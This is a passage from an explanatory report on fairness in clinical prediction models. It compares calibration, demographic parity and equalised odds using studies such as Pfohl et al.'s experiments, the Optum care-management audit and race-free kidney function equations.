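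| Group | Base rate | AUC | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 points |
| Black | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 points |
| Hispanic | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 points |
| Other | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 points |
| White | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 points |

As the theory predicts, ordinary training produced scores that were fairly well calibrated in every group. The model also came close to sufficiency, since at a given score each group's readmission rate differed from the overall rate by less than 0.3 percentage points on average. These errors are small in absolute terms, but readmission is uncommon, so an overestimate of 0.74 points is about an eighth of the base rate for Black patients. The model was also much worse at ranking Black patients by risk than at ranking patients in most other groups.

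The parity penalties generally brought the groups' score distributions closer together, as intended. At a weight of 3.6, the penalty on distributions also raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69, but this change could easily be chance. The researchers tested the models on a tenth of the patients, which would include roughly 780 Black patients, about 45 of whom were readmitted. All ten versions of the model were tested on the same patients, so averaging their results does not remove the chance variation in who was in the test set.

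Pfohl and colleagues found that a parity penalty on differences between men and women hardly affected calibration within either sex, but one on differences between age groups damaged calibration about as much as the penalties for equalised odds did. Some penalised models also violated sufficiency, meaning that the same score corresponded to different risks in different groups. When this effect was large, it mostly affected a few groups, as it did for age groups in the models that predicted death in hospital.

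### Why parity was sometimes cheap

Much of this variation is expected, because under parity two groups' calibration errors must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. Pfohl and colleagues report base rates for every group, so readers can calculate this minimum for the groups whose base rates differ most.

| Prediction | Lowest base rate | Highest base rate | Minimum combined error |
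|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission by sex, Stanford | 4.5% (women) | 5.7% (men) | 1.2 points |
| Readmission by race, Stanford | 4.4% (Other) | 5.8% (Black) | 1.4 points |
| Readmission by age, Stanford | 4.0% (30–44) | 5.6% (55–64) | 1.6 points |
| Death in hospital by age, Stanford | 0.6% (30–44) | 4.0% (75–89) | 3.4 points |
| Readmission by age, claims | 3.5% (18–29) | 16.8% (75–89) | 13.3 points |
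| Stay of a week or more by age, claims | 6.1% (18–29) | 38.6% (75–89) | 32.5 points |

Achieving parity between men and women in readmission scores at Stanford requires just over one point of error, shared between the two groups. Achieving parity between young and old patients in predictions of long stays would make the scores useless as risk estimates for at least one group. A hospital that can achieve parity with little error for one outcome therefore can't assume that it can do so for another.

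Pfohl and colleagues found that penalties for equalised odds and equal opportunity lowered accuracy in nearly every group as the weight of the penalties increased. Parity penalties had mixed effects, sometimes changing accuracy very little and occasionally improving it for one or more groups. In their summary, they say that penalising differences between groups made performance worse almost everywhere, but their detailed results for parity are more favourable than this suggests.

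A penalty for violating one fairness criterion can also bring a model closer to satisfying another. With age as the attribute, the strongest equal-opportunity penalty cut the distance between the groups' readmission scores from 0.041 to 0.001, which is close to full-distribution parity. But accuracy fell sharply in every age group, and a model can reach parity by hardly distinguishing between patients. With sex as the attribute, the same kind of penalty increased the violation of equal opportunity from 0.0056 to 0.0069. Developers should therefore measure a penalty's effects rather than assume that it worked.

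The experiment compared each group with the whole population, which makes large groups look closer to parity than small ones because they make up more of it. Other methods, such as a hard limit on the difference between groups, might achieve the same fairness with less loss of performance. The parity measures covered the whole range of scores rather than a particular clinical threshold, so they do not show how many more or fewer patients a hospital would flag.

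### Equalised odds at the statin thresholds

Foryciarz's account of the 7.5% statin threshold accompanied an experiment that looked at clinical thresholds directly. The researchers used data on 25,619 people from six American cohort studies to predict ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. They divided people into Black women, Black men, other women and other men, and compared three models:

- an ordinary logistic regression
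- the same model recalibrated by group, using a separate formula for each group to convert its scores into observed risks
- a model with a penalty for differences in false-positive and false-negative rates at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, which is a form of equalised odds.

The guideline at the time recommended considering a statin for risk scores above 7.5% and a high-intensity dose for scores above 20%. The researchers therefore estimated the actual risk of people who scored exactly at these thresholds.

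| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalised odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

A doctor who followed the guideline using the equalised-odds model would start offering statins at a risk of about 4%, but would not consider the high-intensity dose until a patient's risk was over 40%. However, false-positive rates at the lower threshold became more similar across the four groups, with their standard deviation falling from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. The model's AUC was 0.822, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model, so comparing AUCs alone would have shown almost no difference.

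Recalibration improved calibration at the 7.5% threshold in all four groups, but it made false-negative rates there less equal, raising their standard deviation from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At the 20% threshold, it worsened calibration in some groups even though the overall figure improved. Among Black men with a score of 20%, the estimated risk went from 16.7%, which was slightly too low, to 27.1%, which was too high. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 19% to 40%. Only 2,562 people were available for recalibration, and few of them were at high risk. Recalibrating by group is sensible in principle, but it needs enough patients near the threshold in each group.

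### Who would benefit from the statins

In 2022, Pfohl and colleagues used insurance records from 5.8 million people to examine whether fairness methods would benefit patients. They trained models to predict ten-year heart risk and calculated the net benefit of using them to prescribe statins at risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20%.

The researchers first tried several ways to make the model work well for every group, including training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in accuracy, and focusing training on the group for which the model performed worst. None consistently gave every group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone together. Some brought small gains, but only because they happened to improve calibration near the threshold. When the researchers corrected each model's thresholds for miscalibration, no method beat ordinary training for any group.

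In one experiment, the training objective penalised violations of equalised odds between groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex. Light penalties did no harm and slightly improved calibration, because the model trained without a penalty had overestimated risk. Heavy penalties pushed everyone's score towards the average, so the model overestimated risk for healthier people and underestimated it for sicker ones. The AUC fell modestly, but net benefit fell clearly in every racial and ethnic group.

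Most of that loss came from miscalibration, and the researchers could recover it by adjusting the thresholds. But the adjustment undid the fairness constraint, leaving error rates about as unequal as under ordinary training, or more so. A health service using these models would have had to choose between more equal error rates and the full benefit of the statins.

About 82% of the people lacked a complete ten-year record because they left the insurer, died or started a statin. To compensate, the researchers gave extra weight to people with complete records who resembled those without them. This standard method assumes that the recorded characteristics capture whatever links a person's heart risk to the chance that their record ends early. That may not hold for people who started a statin, since their doctors presumably had some reason to worry about them.

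### What this implies for parity

Neither statin experiment tested demographic parity. Pfohl and colleagues argue from theory that a parity constraint would reduce benefit in the same ways as an equalised odds constraint does, by worsening calibration or fit, or by producing thresholds that no longer match the balance of benefit and harm.

In their data, the estimated ten-year risk was 13.6% for Black people and 8.3% for Asian people. Full-distribution parity would give both groups the same average score, so the calibration errors in the two groups would add up to at least 5.3 percentage points. That is large relative to the treatment threshold of 7.5%, and at least one group's scores would be substantially miscalibrated.

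It is harder to infer how much benefit patients would lose, because that depends on whether the errors move people across the treatment threshold. In the running example, a penalty on average scores produced nearly 5 points of error in each group without changing anyone's treatment. The Stanford results also show that a parity penalty can do less damage than one for equalised odds. Strong parity constraints would probably reduce the benefit of statins, but the loss may not be the same size as in these experiments.

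### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting is a simpler technique that keeps the same loss function but counts some patients more than others. In a popular version by Kamiran and Calders, each patient's weight is the share of patients expected to have that patient's group and outcome if group and outcome were independent, divided by the actual share.

In the running example, patients in group A with the outcome make up 5% of all patients. If group and outcome were unrelated, they would make up 7.5%, so each gets a weight of 1.5. Patients in group B with the outcome get a weight of 0.75. Patients without the outcome get 0.94 in group A and 1.06 in group B. In the weighted data, 15% of each group has the outcome. A model that takes group as an input will learn risks that fit the weighted data rather than the original population.

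| Actual risk | Score in A after reweighting | Score in B after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.6% |
| 30% | 40.5% | 23.2% |

Suppose a treatment has a risk threshold of 25%. Before reweighting, doctors would treat all 800 patients whose risk is 30%. Afterwards they would still treat the 200 in group A, but none of the 600 in group B.

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used simulated patients to study how often this kind of thing happens. They varied the size of the groups and the gap between their base rates across six conditions, generated 3,000 data sets for each condition, and trained six types of model on each data set. They flagged patients whose predicted risk was at least 50%.

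Reweighting roughly halved the gap in flag rates, but it did so partly by flagging fewer people in the group with more disease. This effect was largest when that group was a minority. With a logistic regression, and a minority whose base rate was 13.5% against 10% for everyone else, the minority's flag rate fell from 12.6% to 11.1%. The model missed 36.8% of the minority's cases, up from 30.7%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The gap between the two groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from the increase in the minority's miss rate. This levelling down would be easy to overlook because overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

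Reweighting harms small groups more because it pulls every group towards the overall base rate, which is close to the largest group's. In these simulations, reweighting would lower a 30% risk to about 25% if the group with more disease was the minority, but only to about 29% if it was the majority. Ionescu and colleagues did not measure calibration, but such a shift is a calibration error because the simulated risks were known to be correct.

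The direction of the effect follows from the formula and held for all six types of model. Its size is less certain, because the simulated predictions were far better than those of most clinical models (logistic regression had an AUC of 0.96) and few preventive treatments have a threshold as high as 50%. The simulations also assumed that every case was recorded. If doctors miss more cases of postpartum depression among minority mothers, for example, those mothers may wrongly appear to be at lower risk. Reweighting would then raise their scores, which could correct part of the error.

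### Removing sex from chest X-ray models

A neural network that reads X-rays first converts each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then converts these into a score. Another program can often work out a patient's sex or race from the representation, even if nobody gave the network this information. This worries many developers, and some have tried to remove the information from the representation.

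Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* that completely removing information about sex from a representation amounts to imposing parity. If the representation has the same distribution in men and women, so does any score calculated from it, and the proof applies.

The researchers tested this on a public collection of chest X-rays, using models trained to detect fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. They removed half of the women with the condition from the data to create a clear difference in base rates between men and women. The table compares ordinary training with their strongest attempt to remove information about sex.

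| | Fluid in lungs: ordinary | Fluid in lungs: sex removed | Enlarged heart: ordinary | Enlarged heart: sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for the condition | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| AUC for guessing sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| Gap in flag rates | 15 points | 1 point | 13 points | 1 point |
| Gap in average prediction error | 1 point | 10 points | 1 point | 7 points |
| Gap in the share of flagged patients with the condition | 8 points | 16 points | 9 points | 17 points |

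This is a fairly direct test of the conflict on medical data. Flag rates became almost equal, but calibration went from nearly the same in both sexes to clearly different. The meaning of a flag also differed more between men and women than before. The AUC for the condition fell by only 0.01, so a developer who checked only accuracy and flag rates would have thought that parity did almost no harm.

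The researchers created part of the gap in base rates themselves, so the numbers are not estimates of what would happen in a hospital. They also averaged results over only three training runs, and the representations still contained some information about sex.

Parikh and colleagues also tried a milder approach that aims at equalised odds by matching the representations separately among patients with and without the condition. It left gaps of 4 to 5 points in flag rates and 5 to 7 points in average prediction error, so calibration was slightly better than with complete removal but still much worse than with ordinary training. They see no reason to prefer complete removal to this method. But they think removing excess information about a patient's group can be useful, and suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits because their methods removed only some of it. Something similar might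 explain why a parity penalty improved the ranking of Black patients at Stanford, if the improvement was real.

Parity may also disappear when a model moves to a new population. A group's flag rate depends on what share of its members have the disease and on how often the model flags people with and without it. In a test on non-medical data, Parikh and colleagues trained models on groups with equal base rates, then made the base rates diverge. The gap in flag rates grew from 2 to 19 points, and calibration worsened. A hospital that buys a model with equal flag rates would need to recheck those rates on its own patients.

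### Recorded outcomes and patients' health

All the experiments on patient data treat the recorded outcome as the true one. The Stanford database covers only Stanford's own hospitals, so a patient readmitted elsewhere would probably be recorded as not readmitted. If this happened more often in one group, a model could be well calibrated to the records and still underestimate that group's risk.

Such errors can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose that both groups in the running example really have a base rate of 20%, but the records miss half of the cases in group A. Raising A's average score from 10% to 20% would then correct the model. Measured against the records, however, this change would appear to add 10 points of calibration error in group A, and the correction would be mistaken for a harm caused by parity. When outcomes are less well measured in some groups than in others,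 Pfohl and colleagues recommend checking calibration against another outcome that does not have this problem, instead of equalising error rates.

The experiments also did not use the models to treat patients. For the models trained on insurance records, the researchers calculated the benefit by assuming that a statin would lower everyone's risk by 27.5%, a figure they derived from average cholesterol levels and earlier trial results. In practice, some patients would decline the drug or stop taking it, and doctors would overrule some of the scores. If this happened more often in one group, the real benefits could be distributed quite differently from the calculated ones.

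For readmission, there is not even an assumed treatment. A flag might lead to a phone call, a home visit or nothing, and the value of equal flag rates depends on which of these follows. Pfohl and colleagues (2020) argue that developers should judge fairness by the effects of the care a model prompts, and should sometimes decide not to use a model. Measuring those effects would require using the models in practice, ideally in a randomised trial, and tracking the health of patients in each group.

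## Audits of systems whose recorded outcome is biased

A risk score can match a hospital's records perfectly and still direct help away from the patients who need it most. This happens under label bias, when the records understate illness more in one group than in another. The best-known audit of a clinical algorithm found this problem in software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Enforcing demographic parity would have made that algorithm's bias worse, although some researchers recommend such criteria when records are unreliable because they don't depend on the records. Training the model to predict an outcome that measures illness more accurately is usually a more effective remedy, and flag rates are more useful for detecting label bias than for correcting it.

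### When half of one group's events go unrecorded

Suppose doctors record every event in group A of the running example but only half of those in group B, perhaps because B's members live further from a hospital. A model that knows each patient's group and has plenty of data will learn the recorded risks, which in group B are half the true ones. The treatment threshold is 20%.

| | Group A | Group B |
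|---|---|---|
| Patients at 5% true risk | 800 | 400 |
| Patients at 30% true risk | 200 | 600 |
| Scores | 5% and 30% | 2.5% and 15% |
| True base rate | 10% | 20% |
| Recorded base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Flag rate at a 20% threshold | 20% | 0% |

The score appears calibrated when checked against the records. Among the 600 patients in group B with a score of 15%, doctors recorded 90 events, or 15%, but 180 actually occurred, or 30%. Doctors using this score would treat all group A patients at 30% risk but none of these 600 group B patients at the same risk.

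A parity check would detect a problem, because the flag rates are 20% and 0%, but its result depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the label bias does no harm, since scores of 15% and 30% both lead to treatment, yet the flag rates differ by 40 points. Comparing the groups' average scores would show no difference, because the average is 10% in both. Matos and colleagues advise caution with that version of parity for a different reason: it compares averages without any measure of uncertainty.

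Enforcing parity would only partly solve the problem. If the hospital flagged the top 20% of group B, it would treat only 200 of the 600 high-risk patients. A model trained on the true outcome would find all 600.

The right flag rates here are 20% for group A and 60% for group B, so biased records alone do not justify equal rates. Equal rates would be right if group B, like group A, had 200 patients at a true risk of 30% and 800 at 5%. Flagging the top 20% of group B would then select the right 200 patients.

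### An algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that selected patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, developed the software, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), the Senate Finance Committee's record of a 2024 hearing. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

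The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the patients, which is rare for commercial software. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3%. It asked the doctors of other patients above the 55th percentile to consider enrolling them.

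The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care in the next. Race was not an input. At the median score, the next year's care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The algorithm was close to calibrated for both groups on cost, its recorded outcome.

The result was very different when the researchers compared scores with health. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

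Costs are a poor measure of illness when people who need care do not get it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Hospitals spent less on surgery and specialist visits for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles, such as transport, work, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' own biases. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated Black patients' needs.

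This is a criticism of the recorded outcome more than of calibration, since the researchers found the bias by checking calibration again, this time against health.

### What parity would have done

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated which patients the hospital would have selected without the gap in health. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next two patients to swap were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

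The simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions. A real model would have to predict that number, so it would probably fall short of 46.5%. When the researchers trained their own model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of the patients it selected were Black. The table converts these shares into approximate flag rates, given that Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample.

| | Black share of flagged patients | Flag rate, Black patients | Flag rate, White patients |
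|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Demographic parity | 11.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Model predicting chronic conditions | 26.7% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| Simulation without the gap in health | 46.5% | 11.7% | 1.8% |

The original algorithm flagged Black patients at 1.6 times the rate of White patients. Demographic parity would have cut Black patients' share of places by a third, although judging by their health it should have risen. A simple parity check would also have misled auditors by making the algorithm appear to favour Black patients.

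Even comparing flag rates with average health might have missed the problem. Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average and White patients 1.2, the same 1.6 ratio as their flag rates, so a hospital could have concluded that its flag rates matched need almost exactly. But the programme automatically considered only the top 3%, and a modest difference in average health can mean a much larger difference in who is among the very sickest.

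Conditional demographic parity would have helped correct the bias if the hospital had used chronic illness as the legitimate factor. But a hospital that can measure illness well enough to apply this criterion can also train a model to predict illness.

### Changing the outcome

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

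| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients but changed the other figures much less. The switch has a drawback if a hospital's main aim is to control its budget, because the selected patients would account for less of its spending. But they would have more of the illnesses the programme exists to manage.

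After the researchers contacted the developer, it repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried predicting an index that combined health with costs, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process and added no fairness constraint.

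Some improvement was predictable, since the new index included health and bias was measured by counting illnesses. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can remove much of a large bias without requiring equal flag rates or giving the model patients' race.

### What happened after the audit

New York's health and financial regulators soon wrote to UnitedHealth Group, telling it to show that the software was not discriminatory or stop using it (quoted in FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Optum replied that the study's conclusions were "misleading" because health systems consider much more than cost when they select patients (Morse, *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*).

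The audit had already tested, at one hospital, the defence that doctors correct the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, and the difference could easily be chance. If it had chosen the people with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected very little of the bias, though doctors elsewhere may have done better.

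The later history of the software is less clear. Chakradeo and colleagues write that revising the algorithm to remove its assumptions about cost successfully addressed the disparity. That fits the joint experiment, but the experiment was not an audit of the software that hospitals went on to use. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate committee that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today", but did not name them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Ron Wyden, said that the federal health department did not really oversee such systems.

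Obermeyer also asked developers to stop describing predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". This change would cost little and would let hospitals know what they were buying. Some vendors have tested their own products. Milliman, an actuarial firm, examined two of its risk models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and reported no sign of racial bias. Buyers reading such a report should check which outcome the vendor tested against, since Optum's algorithm would also have passed a test based on costs.

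Larger databases alone would not solve the problem. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, told the Senate Finance Committee that databases covering all insurers help developers avoid the biases that come from training on a narrow group of patients. But she warned that insurance claims record the care people used, which may differ from the care they needed.

Label bias can also occur when the recorded outcome is somebody's decision. According to KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 84% of health insurers in a 2025 survey across 16 states used AI or machine learning for purposes such as detecting fraud and deciding whether to approve care in advance. Obermeyer argues that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions will repeat any unjust denials among them. Such a model could be perfectly calibrated, but only for predicting the insurer's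 decisions.

### Estimating what the records miss

When no better outcome is available, researchers can sometimes estimate how many cases the records miss. If doctors record a share q of the events in a group, and this share is the same for everyone in it, then:

True risk = score / q

In group B of the example, q is 0.5, so dividing by q changes scores of 2.5% and 15% to 5% and 30%. The estimate of q does not have to be precise, because with a treatment threshold of 20%, any estimate from 0.13 to 0.75 leads doctors to treat the 600 high-risk patients and nobody else in the group.

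The records alone are not enough to determine q, because Group B's 100 recorded events might be all the events that happened or only half of them. Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* reprints a 2020 essay in which Kusner and Loftus point out that many causal explanations can fit the same data. They recommend using experiments and expert knowledge to choose between explanations, and testing how much the results depend on unobserved factors. Trying a range of values for q, as above, is a simple test of this dependence.

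In *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) looked for missed cases among older patients at UCLA Health. They compared the share of patients with a diagnosis to the share expected from population studies.

| | Expected | Diagnosed | Diagnosed as a share of expected | Flagged by the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.0% | 4.3% | 43% | 18.7% |
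| African American | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% | 22.0% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 14.0% | 4.3% | 31% | 18.5% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% | 19.3% |

If the population estimates apply to UCLA's patients, doctors had diagnosed fewer than a third of the expected cases among African American and Latino patients. Tran and colleagues treated the status of patients without a diagnosis as unknown, whereas an ordinary model would treat them all as healthy. They labelled the undiagnosed patients most likely to have the condition as additional cases, until the share of cases in each group was close to the expected figure, and trained a new model on these labels.

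Patients counted as probable cases in the test if they had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, or other diagnoses or medicines that suggest the disease. The new model found 77% to 81% of these patients in each group, while ordinary models found 39% to 53%. In some groups, the new model's flags were slightly less accurate than those of the best ordinary model.

The two standards give different results. Tran and colleagues chose a threshold for each group so that the flag rate would match the share of probable cases. The resulting flag rates are all between 18% and 22%, which is close to demographic parity, but the expected rates range from 7.4% to 18.6%. For East Asian patients, the model flags more than twice the expected share. This may be because the other diagnoses and medicines also pick up people with a different illness.

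Genetic data provided a more independent check, because genes do not depend on access to a doctor. Among White, Latino and East Asian patients, those flagged by the model had a higher genetic risk than those not flagged. The researchers did not report the same result for African American patients, who were among those with the most missing diagnoses.

Correcting for a group's average rate of missing cases also fails if the rate varies within the group. Suppose half of group B's patients at each level of risk have a regular doctor who records every event, and the other half have no doctor and no recorded events. Half of the group's events are missing, as before. If the model can identify the patients without a doctor, it will give them a score of zero, and dividing that score by 0.5 leaves it at zero. The hospital would miss 300 of the 600 high-risk patients. Parity at 20% would be worse,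 because all 200 places would go to people who have a doctor.

### Comparing flag rates with known differences in illness

Flag rates are a more informative test when researchers already know roughly how common an illness is in each group. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, used them this way for depression around childbirth. Earlier models trained on diagnoses and prescriptions rated White women at higher risk than Black women, although the illness is more common among women from racial and ethnic minorities. These women are less likely to receive screening and follow-up care, so doctors record fewer of their cases.

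Wong and colleagues therefore used a different outcome. Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles routinely gives patients a depression screening questionnaire after a live birth, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The researchers trained models to predict the questionnaire results, using data on 19,430 patients. They measured the gap in flag rates to check whether the models reproduced the known pattern of illness, and did not aim for a gap of zero.

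The models recovered the pattern. On average, their flag rates were 23.8 percentage points higher for minority patients than for non-Hispanic White patients, and their false-negative rates were 18.4 points lower. The researchers then reweighted the training data, which moves a model towards parity. The gap in flag rates shrank to 2.2 points, and the false-negative rate became 1.8 points higher for minority patients than for White patients.

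Someone who wanted equal false-negative rates might prefer the reweighted models, since a gap of 1.8 points is much closer to zero. Wong and colleagues worried about the direction of the change, because missed diagnoses were already a particular problem for minority women.

The original models probably exaggerated the difference between groups, though. Minority patients' odds of a positive result were 1.47 times those of White patients on one questionnaire and 1.38 times on the other. Whatever the underlying rates, an odds ratio of 1.47 cannot produce a gap of more than about 10 percentage points. The models' gap of 23.8 points therefore seems too large, although the comparison is rough because the researchers averaged the two results differently. The models had AUCs of only about 0.61 to 0.64, and race was one of their inputs. When a model barely separates individuals, a patient's group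 can determine whether they cross the threshold. A hospital that uses flag rates as a warning sign should therefore check the size of the gap as well as its direction.

### True need is also hard to measure

The better outcome measures in these studies are also flawed. Wong and colleagues cite research in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms on depression questionnaires than other women with equivalent diagnoses. A model that predicts questionnaire results could still underestimate their risk. The researchers argue that this bias is easier to correct than missing diagnoses, since a hospital can lower the score that counts as a positive result.

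The Optum audit counted chronic conditions using diagnoses in health records. If doctors overlooked more illness in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the audit found. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but a hospital has results only for the patients it tested.

Errors can also enter through a score's inputs. Chakradeo and colleagues discuss scores that track the activity of inflammatory bowel disease in children. Families with low health literacy may report fewer symptoms, which lowers the child's score and can delay treatment. Choosing a better outcome would not correct this error, because the unreported symptoms would still be missing from the inputs.

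Even a perfect measure of illness would not show which patients would benefit most from extra care, although Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest will. The audit measured which patients the algorithm selected, not how many hospital stays or deaths the bias caused.

Every measure of need has weaknesses, so evidence of label bias is more convincing when measures with different weaknesses agree. In the Optum audit, diagnoses, blood pressure readings and blood tests all suggested that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. It is hard to think of one recording error that would explain all three results. In the Alzheimer's study, the population estimates and the hospital's own data both suggest that doctors missed many cases, but they imply different numbers of patients that a model should flag in each group.

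## Comparisons of clinical equations with and without race

Changing the recorded outcome can reduce a model's bias without any fairness constraint. Another common change is to remove race from the inputs, as American laboratories, transplant centres and heart specialists have recently done. This changes each group's flag rate and the accuracy of its scores, so it can improve or worsen either demographic parity or calibration. In most of the comparisons below, estimates without race were less accurate for at least one group, but the effect on most patients' health was probably small. For estimating kidney function, adding a second blood test makes race almost unnecessary.

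### What happens when a model loses an input

Removing race has no effect if the other inputs already contain all the information race would add. It matters when the same test result indicates different risks in different groups. The table gives two invented examples, each with 1,000 patients per group and a threshold of 8%. The left column uses the blood test from the single-threshold example, where a given result indicates twice the risk in group B. In the right column, the groups have the same risks, but group B's readings run one level higher.

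| | Same reading, higher risk in B | Same risk, higher readings in B |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 negative (5% risk), 200 positive (30%) | 800 low (5% risk), 200 medium (30%) |
| Group B | 800 negative (10% risk), 200 positive (60%) | 800 medium (5% risk), 200 high (30%) |
| Flag rates in A and B, model with race | 20% and 100% | 20% and 20% |
| Scores without race | 7.5% negative, 45% positive | 5% low, 10% medium, 30% high |
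| Flag rates in A and B, model without race | 20% and 20% | 20% and 100% |

The models with race are calibrated in both groups. On the left, removing race makes the flag rates equal, but the model is no longer calibrated. On the right, removing race makes the flag rates unequal and also loses calibration. Everyone with a medium reading now gets a score of 10%, although the actual risk is 30% in group A and 5% in group B.

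Removing race can also make scores more accurate for a group if the race term was wrong. In the earlier example, doctors recorded only half of group B's events, so a model that uses each patient's group gives B's high-risk patients a score of 15%, although their true risk is 30%. A model that doesn't use the group gives high-risk patients in both groups about 19%, which is closer to the true risk for B but further from it for A. At a threshold of 16%, the first model would miss all 600 high-risk patients in group B, and the second would flag them.

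### Kidney function

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The standard American equation, from 2009, also used race, because Black participants in earlier studies had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured GFR. The equation therefore gave a Black patient a higher estimate than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine, age and sex.

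In *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021), Inker, Eneanya and colleagues tested two ways of removing race from GFR estimates. The first used the 2009 equation's estimate for a non-Black patient for everyone, as some hospitals had begun to do. The second used a new equation fitted without race, now known as the 2021 equation. They compared the estimates with direct measurements in 4,050 people, 579 of them Black. The table shows the median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

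| Equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009, race term dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The 2021 equation's error for Black participants was about the same size as the old equation's but in the opposite direction. Its error for all other participants was nearly eight times as large as the old equation's, and the gap in error between the two groups more than doubled.

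The gap is 7.6 in both race-free versions because neither can give different estimates to two people with the same creatinine, age and sex. Developers can only decide how to divide the error between the groups. Dropping the race term puts nearly all of it on Black patients, while refitting the equation divides it according to the racial makeup of the development data. When Inker and colleagues varied the Black share of those data from 0 to 100%, each group's error changed but the gap did not. The gap is also more certain than the individual errors. After an adjustment for differences in how the studies measured GFR, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate for Black participants and too low for the rest, but the gap was unchanged.

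Under every equation, at least 85% of estimates in both groups were within 30% of the measured value. An error of 4 units makes no difference to many patients, but it matters near a cut-off. A GFR below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, so the 2021 equation raises the estimated share of Black Americans with the disease and lowers the share of other Americans. Black patients may get treatment earlier, but some will be wrongly diagnosed or lose access to drugs that are unsafe at a low GFR. Non-Black patients risk later treatment, missed diagnoses and drugs that are unsafe for them.

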